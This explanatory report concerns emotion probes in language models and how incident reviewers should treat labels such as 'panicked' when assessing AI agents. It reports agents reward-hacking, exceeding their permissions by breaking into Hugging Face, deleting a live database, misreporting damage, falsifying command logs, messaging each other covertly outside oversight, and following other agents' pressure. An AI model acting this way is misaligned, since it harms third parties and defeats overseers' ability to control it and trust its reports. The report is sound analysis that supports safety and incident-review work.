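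This kind of training could stop a model from writing about distress without removing whatever caused it. The model might then act on a state that nobody could see in its text. To check for this, Soligo and colleagues took activations from the middle of the network and worked out which words those activations would favour if the model had to choose a word at that point. They averaged how strongly the activations favoured about 1,200 emotion words and compared this with the average for ordinary conversations.

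In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger reading averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the retrained version processed the same text, its average readings for negative emotions never rose above 0.2. The original model's readings were also high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words appeared, so the measure was not just detecting emotional words that had already appeared.

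Training only the last 20 layers did not work well, but training just layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. This also suggests that the method changed more than the final choice of words, since otherwise training the last layers should probably have been enough.

This is reasonable evidence that the training reduced the internal signal in Gemma, but the measure finds emotions by looking for a leaning towards emotion words, which the training had just discouraged. It would miss a state that made Gemma more likely to cheat but no more likely to write "angry". Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when researchers have only the sentiment of the text to check against. They also didn't test whether the retrained model broke fewer rules, so their results can't show whether the training improved its behaviour or only changed its language.

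The researchers expect the problem to be more serious in more capable models, which might learn to hide anger at a user and still act on it. Gemma's incoherent breakdowns suggest that it can't manage its output strategically in this way. The researchers therefore warn against training emotion out of a model's written reasoning, where reviewers may need it as a warning. Reviewers would probably lose little if this were done to Gemma, because its frustrated tone didn't help predict misbehaviour.

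### When the text and the internal signal disagree

A model's text can be emotional or calm, and the emotion signal in its activations can be high or low. Researchers have documented all four combinations, but in only two of these cases did they also test for misbehaviour:

| Text | Internal signal | Documented case | Later misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | High | Gemma 3 27B after seven rejections | 65% of opportunities, against 49% after neutral replies |
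| Emotional | Low | Gemma 3 27B on impossible puzzles | Not tested |
| Calm | High | Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered towards desperation | More reward hacking |
| Calm | Low | Gemma 3 27B after training on 280 pairs | Not tested |

"High" and "low" are relative here, because nobody has established a level at which a model counts as distressed.

After seven rejections, Gemma's text and activations both showed frustration. Its activation readings for frustration and desperation were 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations higher than in the comparison conversations, and the judge rated its replies 4.6 out of 10 for frustration on average. A reviewer who called Gemma "frustrated" would have been correct, but to predict what it would do next, they would also have needed to know that it had access to an answer key.

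The impossible puzzles are the best example of emotional text without a matching probe signal. The judge scored Gemma's final replies at 5.8 after rejection and 3.1 in the comparison conversations, but the frustration probe's reading didn't change significantly. The evidence is weak because Jhaveri and colleagues used only twelve scenarios, and Gemma already sounded somewhat frustrated in the comparison conversations, so the reading may have been high in both. Still, a reader couldn't have told from the text that the probe would respond to rejected requests but not to rejected puzzles.

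Reviewers should worry most about a strong internal signal behind calm text, but the clearest example is artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated more under desperation steering while its prose stayed composed. The "resigned" programming session in Anthropic's June report was unsteered, but there the model only wound down its work. Nobody has published a set of ordinary runs that combine calm text with a strong internal signal and counted how many ended in misbehaviour, so we don't know how much a calm transcript should reassure us.

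The injected pain state in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* is only a partial example of this, because the emotion showed in the models' writing even though they didn't report it. With the pain direction added, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials. In separate reporting tests, it named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. But when an unsteered model read answers written by steered models, it could recognise the injected emotion. This suggests that a reviewer may learn more from reading what an agent wrote during a run than from asking it afterwards how it felt.

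A model may be unsafe even when its text is calm and the signal is low, since Gemma often misbehaved without any rejections that could frustrate it. The signal may also have been high earlier in the run, because task badness in Qwen falls after a cheat.

### What carries over to the next run

People who say that an agent panicked usually want to know whether it will do so again. The answer depends on whether "panicked" refers to a passing state, a state that would return if the model had the transcript in its context, or a lasting tendency of that version of the model.

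A passing state can disappear within a single conversation. One neutral turn, an unrelated question about a refrigerator, ended Gemma's frustrated tone. If "frustrated" described only Gemma's tone on the previous turn, the label no longer applied one message later.

However, a state can influence later choices without being visible in the text. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this cache to separate a state from the words around it. They had seven open models read passages about different "zones" and later choose between the zones. For some passages, they steered the models towards a good or bad state while the cache was being built, then stopped. The models' later choices shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering,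 although every visible word was the same. Jhaveri and colleagues note that two models, including Gemma 3 27B, did not show the effect robustly.

In an ordinary run, the model computes the cache from the text alone, so a state can return in a new run if someone pastes in the old conversation or the software reloads it.

A partial record may bring back part of the state. Berg and Kaiser also found that steering changed what models wrote about the zones, and that these words alone shifted later choices. An agent's notes to itself about a hopeless task could influence its next run in a similar way, though Berg and Kaiser didn't test this with working agents.

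It's also hard to predict what behaviour a record will prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma 32 examples of an assistant replying calmly to complaints about its failures, hoping it would copy the calm, but the examples made it more negative. Perhaps the complaints influenced it more than the replies did. If so, a handover note that says "the last five attempts failed, stay calm" could also make a model more negative.

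Researchers can look for a lasting tendency by giving different versions of a model the same text and comparing what they do. Soligo and colleagues gave six models the first 20 tokens of responses that later became distressed. From these neutral openings, the ordinary version of Gemma produced highly negative text in 6% of continuations. The base version, which had learned only to predict text, did so in 2%, and the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo did so in none. Later training therefore seems to have made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. Because this tendency is part of the model, it will be present at the start of every run.

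The retrained versions of Gemma that Jhaveri and colleagues tested on identical histories allow the same comparison for misbehaviour. Besides the joyful version, they included one that had learned from its own maths solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, along with examples in which it found and fixed a mistake. The published differences give roughly these rates of misbehaviour:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | After seven neutral replies | After seven rejections |
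|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 65% |
| Neutral narration | 31% | 48% |
| Joyful character | 33% | 36% |

The retrained neutral-narration version misbehaved about as often after seven rejections as the original did after none, so the choice between these two versions matters about as much as the history of rejection. Rejection made little difference to how often the joyful version misbehaved. A label such as "frustrated" describes only what happened in one conversation, so it would not capture the difference between versions.

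Tone did not predict these differences well. After rejection, the neutral-narration version sounded only slightly less frustrated than the original (4.0 out of 10 instead of 4.6), but it misbehaved about a quarter less often. Of the five retrained versions that Jhaveri and colleagues tested, the joyful one sounded calmest, but the one trained on documents that presented failure as normal misbehaved least and had the lowest frustration reading on the probe. Ranking the five versions by probe reading gave almost the same order as ranking them by misbehaviour rate, while ranking them by tone did not. Five versions are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that probes may be more useful than tone for comparing versions as well as for monitoring runs.

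### The welfare, value and pain axes

If models have lasting emotional tendencies, a single direction might measure how things are going for a model in any situation. Researchers proposed several candidate directions in 2026. These directions predict or change some later behaviour, but mostly not the kinds that appear in incident reports.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained several models to navigate a maze designed to have no emotional meaning, rewarding some moves and punishing others. They extracted one direction for rewarded paths and another for punished paths. The two were nearly opposite, so together they form an axis, which the researchers interpret as an estimate of how well or badly the model is doing relative to its goals.

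When the researchers steered models with the punishment direction on tasks unrelated to mazes, the models described themselves more negatively, refused more requests, expressed more uncertainty and repeatedly went back over their work. The same happened in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used a representation that already existed. The direction may therefore help predict hesitation and giving up, but these tests didn't measure cheating or destructive actions.

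Jhaveri and colleagues doubt that a measure of this kind can predict much by itself. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat, but it might also give up or become more cautious, and each calls for a different response. They found that rejection moved Gemma along a copy of the welfare axis, most strongly on ordinary requests. But someone who knew that Gemma was doing badly still couldn't tell which of these it would do next.

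The value axis, which Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, supports a narrower prediction about whether a model will persist with its approach or change course. Steering Qwen along the axis also changed how much it explained. On programming problems, it wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments when steered towards high value, and longer ones with rambling comments about its thinking when steered towards low value.

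Training can shift readings on this axis. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over others in a list. The preferred word had the highest value reading in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. The researchers then asked some of these copies to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, and those copies explained their code less, as if they were more confident in it. Copies that had learned to avoid a word explained their code more when they had to use it. A high reading can therefore come from a preference learned in training and doesn't guarantee that the work is going well.

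Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether training a model to be misaligned makes it assign higher value to misaligned actions. This matters for safety because, if it does, a model could become more settled and explain itself less just as it starts to misbehave, and a monitor that looked for distress would miss the misbehaviour.

The pain axis comes closest to measuring how people treat a model. Tagliabue and colleagues built it in 25 open models by comparing sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with sentences about related things, such as fear and bad news. They measured it in 420 short conversations. The reading was highest when a user gaslit the model (0.85 standard deviations above average) or kept rejecting its work (0.72). It was lowest when a user described their own physical pain, such as a migraine or broken arm (−1.43). Threats to shut the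 model down raised the fear reading much more than the pain reading.

Other researchers have questioned what the axis represents. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averages of these vectors also separated painful sentences from everyday ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, so a language model's ability to do this doesn't by itself show that it represents pain. The language models did better than the word vectors on harder comparisons, such as separating pain from intense positive experiences. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* confirmed that, in some early and middle layers, the axis responds to harm aimed at the model and not to a user's suffering, but found the opposite in late layers.

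A high reading on the axis in an ordinary conversation was a poor predictor of harm. The kinds of abuse that raise the reading never led Qwen 2.5 32B to press the button that deleted a user's photos, although steering the model along the same axis often did.

A prediction based on the name "pain" also turned out to be wrong. Animals and people in pain usually try to relieve it, so Tagliabue and colleagues offered the same model a button described as relieving its pain and another that did nothing. The model chose relief 86% of the time without steering, but only 56% with the pain direction added.

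In trials where getting relief also caused some harm, the steered model was much more likely to press the button again if the first press had not stopped the steering. This at first looked like relief-seeking, but the effect was almost as large when the researchers steered with random directions unrelated to pain.

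## What incident reviewers should do with emotional descriptions

Before anyone understands what happened in an AI incident, reviewers must judge how serious it is, whether to stop the system, what probably caused it, how likely it is to happen again and whom to tell. Engineers call this triage. A word like "panicked" can help reviewers decide where to look for the cause and what to test when estimating recurrence. It should have almost no influence on the other decisions, which depend on what the system did and what it can still reach.

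### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because the agents' reasoning contained a lot of emotional language, and investigators had far more evidence than outsiders have about the Replit deletion. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But they could install software through a shared server called Artifactory, and they discovered they could leave one another messages there by creating folders with long names.

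*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how this led about 700 agents to attack another company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

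Their explanation is that the agents started looking for ways to cheat because they were stuck on impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. The search led the agents to Artifactory and the message board, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

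OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the agents' conduct: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged the main model's conduct, because attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one training run and were then reinforced.

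Neither explanation relies on the agents' emotions. That doesn't show that emotion played no part, since nobody studied it systematically.

### Severity

Severity depends on the damage, how much worse the outcome could easily have been, and how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents on two scales, both of which a reviewer can apply without knowing whether the agent was sorry. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence.

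Reviewers shouldn't lower an incident's grade because the agent apologised, since it usually won't remember the incident in its next run. They should also check any list of the damage in the apology. A false claim that data can't be recovered, like the Replit agent's, can make an incident worse by stopping people from trying to recover it.

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident apologised too. They had set up scripts to alert the message board when the scorer read their flag, and they apologised to the other agents after triggering the scripts by accident. Anyone who counted apologies as a sign of good character would have given them credit for being considerate, even though they and the agents they apologised to were cheating.

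Reviewers should be equally cautious about expressions of conscience. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. A few agents wrote similar things and stayed out of the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what agents did, so reviewers should credit an agent with restraint only when its actions show it.

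"Panicked" can also make an incident seem less serious because it implies that the agent didn't know what it was doing. A reviewer who accepts the label may not check the transcript for evidence that the agent recognised the action as forbidden and took it anyway, which would place the incident higher on METR's overreach scale.

AI reviewers can be too charitable as well. Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy recheck the case, it suggested that the first review may have overstated the problem,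 because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A sensible precaution is to grade severity from a bare list of actions before reading the agent's reasons for them.

### Containment

Responders can decide whether to stop a system without knowing why it misbehaved. They need to know whether it is still running, what it can access and whether they could reverse its next action.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents in June. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a check of many possible entrances to a network. Responders traced it to the run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Responders didn't find evidence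 of the administrator access until 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because responders can follow it before they understand the incident. It suits alerts about actions, such as a port sweep or an attempt to use someone else's password. It would work badly for alerts based on distress readings, which go off in so many honest runs.

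Calm text is no reason for reviewers to delay. Some of the earliest warning signs in this case were polite requests. On 12 May an agent that couldn't get a protein database file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The message that started the July board asked for ideas about a bug. When Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Yet by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cheated while writing composed prose.

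Responders should not try to contain an agent by calming it down. Reassurance only partly reduced distress in Gemma, and nobody has shown that it stops an agent from deleting files. Removing the agent's permission to delete files prevents the deletions whatever state the agent is in.

### Cause

An emotional label offered as an explanation is a hypothesis, and the Hugging Face incident shows how a plausible one can miss the most useful fact. "Desperate" seems to fit because many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve, kept going for a very long time, and tried increasingly risky things. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues mention the incident when they suggest that impossible tasks may put a model under something like pressure. They may be right, but the investigators had no way to measure the internal state of the model behind about 95% of the activity. They couldn't query it because OpenAI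 had deactivated it and locked it away.

Many of the agents found the flag days before the attack ended, but they continued because of a mistaken belief about the scorer. If they had been desperate to find the flag, they should have stopped once they had it. Telling them how the scorer worked would probably have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, though they might then have cheated by submitting the flag. A reviewer who accepted "desperate" as the explanation would have had no reason to ask what the agents believed about their scoring.

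The investigators' evidence about motives is better than an apology because the agents wrote down their reasons before or during the act, without an angry user demanding them. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour and tag every reason each attacker gave. Of these attackers, 97 cited getting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of other runs, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail, and a model's stated reasons can be incomplete.

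When an agent says it panicked, a reviewer should therefore check the transcript for a possible trigger, such as an error message or an unexpected result, and for a change in the agent's behaviour before the act. If the transcript contains neither, the confession adds little. If it contains both, the reviewer can test the hypothesis that the trigger led to the act by rerunning the agent without it.

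### Turning a label into entries that people can check

When a report says that an agent was panicked or desperate, a reviewer can replace the word with the circumstances that usually lead people to use it. Six entries cover most of them. Here they are for the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face attack:

| Entry | Replit deletion | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts so far | Unknown; database queries reportedly came back empty | No published count per agent; OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
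| Turns since progress | Unknown | Unpublished; many agents ran for days |
| Instructions in conflict | A code freeze; any competing instruction is unknown | Retrieve the flag, but only through a flaw that often made this impossible |
| Permissions held | Could change the live database | Could use a shared software server |
| Forbidden shortcut within reach | None reported | The agents could calculate the flag from public information |
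| Internal measurement | None published | None available to the investigators |

With these entries, "the agent panicked and deleted the database" becomes something like this:

> During a code freeze, an agent with permission to change the live database ran a command that wiped it. The user says he had told it eleven times not to make changes. Its database queries had reportedly come back empty. We do not know how many attempts had failed or how long it had gone without progress. Nobody measured its internal state. When questioned afterwards, it wrote that it had panicked and that it had assumed the command was safe.

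The new version is longer and less satisfying to read, but it shows clearly what information is missing. Someone at Replit could check the logs for failed attempts in a few minutes, and might find none. The new version also draws attention to the agent's permissions, which Replit has since restricted. It keeps the agent's own words, with a note that the agent gave them after the act and in answer to a question.

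The Hugging Face case shows that reviewers should also record what the agent believed about its circumstances and what other agents told it. An agent with false beliefs can be dangerous without showing any sign of distress. In one set of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent in that position could calmly attack a real company's server, thinking the server was part of the exercise.

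Where possible, reviewers should take the entries from logs that the agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts with falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. In one, the agent seemed to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, though they acknowledged that more sophisticated ones would have been harder to spot.

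### Estimating whether it will happen again

The most direct way to estimate recurrence is to restart the run from a saved state shortly before the misbehaviour and count how often the agent does the same thing. Suppose a company does this 20 times with its database agent and it deletes the database in three of them. The estimated rate is 3/20, or 15%, but with so few runs the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also use for their cheating rates, gives a reasonable range:

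$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate (0.15), $n$ is the number of restarts (20), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This comes to

$$\frac{0.246\pm0.184}{1.192}\approx 0.05 \text{ to } 0.36$$

The data are therefore compatible with a rate from about 5% to 36%. That range is wide, but even the low end is too high for the deletion to be a rare accident. If the agent got into the same state ten more times, the chance of at least one more deletion would be about 40% at the low end and 99% at the high end. With 200 restarts and 30 deletions, the estimate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 11% to 21%.

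If the agent never deletes the database in 20 restarts, the upper end of the confidence interval for its deletion rate is still 16%, so the result provides only limited reassurance.

The 15% applies only to runs that reach the saved state. To forecast incidents in ordinary use, the company also needs to know how often sessions reach a similar state. If one in 200 does, the company should expect seven or eight deletions from about 50 such sessions in the next 10,000. Uncertainty in the 15% alone makes anything from about 3 to 18 deletions plausible. A label like "panicked" doesn't provide either rate, though it may help someone decide which sessions count as similar.

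The restart has to reproduce whatever could have affected the agent's choice, including the exact model version, its instructions, the software around it, its tools and permissions, the randomness setting and the full conversation, not a summary. It should run on a copy of the files and databases as they were at the time, so that a deletion does no harm. The copy should also be realistic, because signs of a test may change the model's behaviour.

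The software and instructions around a model can greatly affect how often it misbehaves. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The break-in rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions used for the public version of ChatGPT. If a similar change reduced a 15% deletion rate to 0.15%, a reviewer who restarted the agent 20 times in the wrong set-up would see no deletions about 97% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the original run was a fluke.

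The influence of other agents is harder to reproduce in a restart. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the Hugging Face attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers. After that, participation rose to over 90%. Restarting one of these agents with an empty message board would probably make it look much safer than it was. If 20 restarted agents shared a board, they could influence one another, but the Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent, so each restart would need its own copy of the board.

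The restart point also matters. One step before the deletion, the agent may already have a plan to delete, and the result will mostly measure how often it carries out that plan. Restarting from several earlier points would show when the deletion became likely.

Restarts can also test whether the emotional language affects the deletion rate. A reviewer could run one batch with the original transcript, another with the agent's anguished remarks rewritten in neutral language, and a third with the remarks kept but the earlier failures removed. If neutral wording lowers the deletion rate, the emotional language contributed to the deletions. If only removing the failures lowers it, the number of failures is the better thing to monitor. Twenty runs are too few for this test. The reviewer would need about 140 in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 15% to 5%.

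Usually only the company that runs the agent can do any of this, and only if it keeps the model available. OpenAI had good security reasons to restrict access to the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the restriction also prevented its own researchers from using it.

### Whom to notify

The people to notify are those the incident has harmed, those who can stop it spreading and those with the authority to act. In the Hugging Face case, they included Hugging Face, the company that makes Artifactory, other services the agents had got into, and the people whose login details the agents had found online. A reviewer can work out this list from what the agents accessed, and it stays the same whether the agents were excited or desperate.

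In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board, and responders saw this again on 27 June. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered, and the tests resumed two days later. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

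The wording of a report can keep it from reaching every team that needs it. "The model panicked" sounds like a matter for people who study model behaviour, while "port sweep from a test machine" sounds like one for network security. The Hugging Face incident needed both teams. A report is more likely to reach both if it separately describes the model's action, its access and its apparent reason.

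Users mainly need to know what the agent changed and whether they can restore it. A company can share the agent's apology with them, but someone should check the agent's damage report before the company passes it on.

### What reporting schemes record

Public reporting schemes focus on harm. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Replit deletion lists the industries involved, who was affected, the types of harm, the business function and the AI system's task, and explains why the event counts as an incident. It has no field for the agent's own account, failed attempts, conflicting instructions or permissions. Someone could use the monitor to count incidents that caused economic harm, but not to find those in which an agent had repeatedly failed beforehand.

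The EU AI Act also defines serious incidents by their consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report an incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. They must also investigate, and until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction helps preserve the evidence needed for a restart. The article does not require providers to record what the system said about its own conduct.

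METR's proposals for investigations come closer to what a forecaster needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A restart must reproduce most of these details.

Incident reports would benefit from a field for the agent's own account, as long as it is separate from the field for the cause. It should contain the agent's exact words, the question that prompted them, how long after the event the agent answered, and whether the agent still had access to the original conversation. Researchers could then compare many such accounts with what investigators later established and find out how often the agents are right.

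### Why keep the emotional words

Reviewers would lose some useful information if incident reports banned emotional descriptions, though a ban would be simpler. Emotional outbursts often come when something important has happened. When agents found the message board, one wrote "OH MY GOD!" and announced that it had found other agents. A reviewer who searched the transcripts for similar exclamations would have quickly found one of the key moments of the incident. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that even staff who are used to false alarms would find such lines hard to ignore. The commenter also worried that future agents might react less excitedly, which would make this kind of search less reliable.

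In the same discussion, a reader asked how common emotional language was in the transcripts, and whether strong emotion might have contributed to the agents' bad choices. One of the investigators replied that excitement seemed common, but that they had been more likely to look at moments when agents made a breakthrough and had not studied emotional language systematically. The reader suggested doing so in future, since a basic summary might be cheap compared with the rest of an investigation. That seems right, since Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and counting emotional expressions would add little to that cost.

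Reviewers would need to compare the count with one from ordinary runs of the same model, and they should record whether the emotional language came before or after the misbehaviour. If agents that later attacked Hugging Face had sounded more agitated beforehand than agents that were given the same impossible tasks but didn't attack it, that would be evidence that emotional language is a warning sign. If both groups sounded the same, reviewers could stop paying attention to emotional language for that model.

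Emotional language can also lead a reviewer to the wrong prediction. One agent on the message board, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, and then tried to put it off. Under pressure from another agent, it wrote in what it called an "emotional check" that its gut was against going ahead. A reviewer who stopped reading there would have predicted that it would refuse. It then reasoned that the experiment would help many other agents and that fairness required it to keep its promise. It apparently decided to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. The passage was still worth a reviewer's attention because it showed that other agents were pressing KAM1196A to sacrifice its own task, and the reviewer could then look for similar pressure in other runs.
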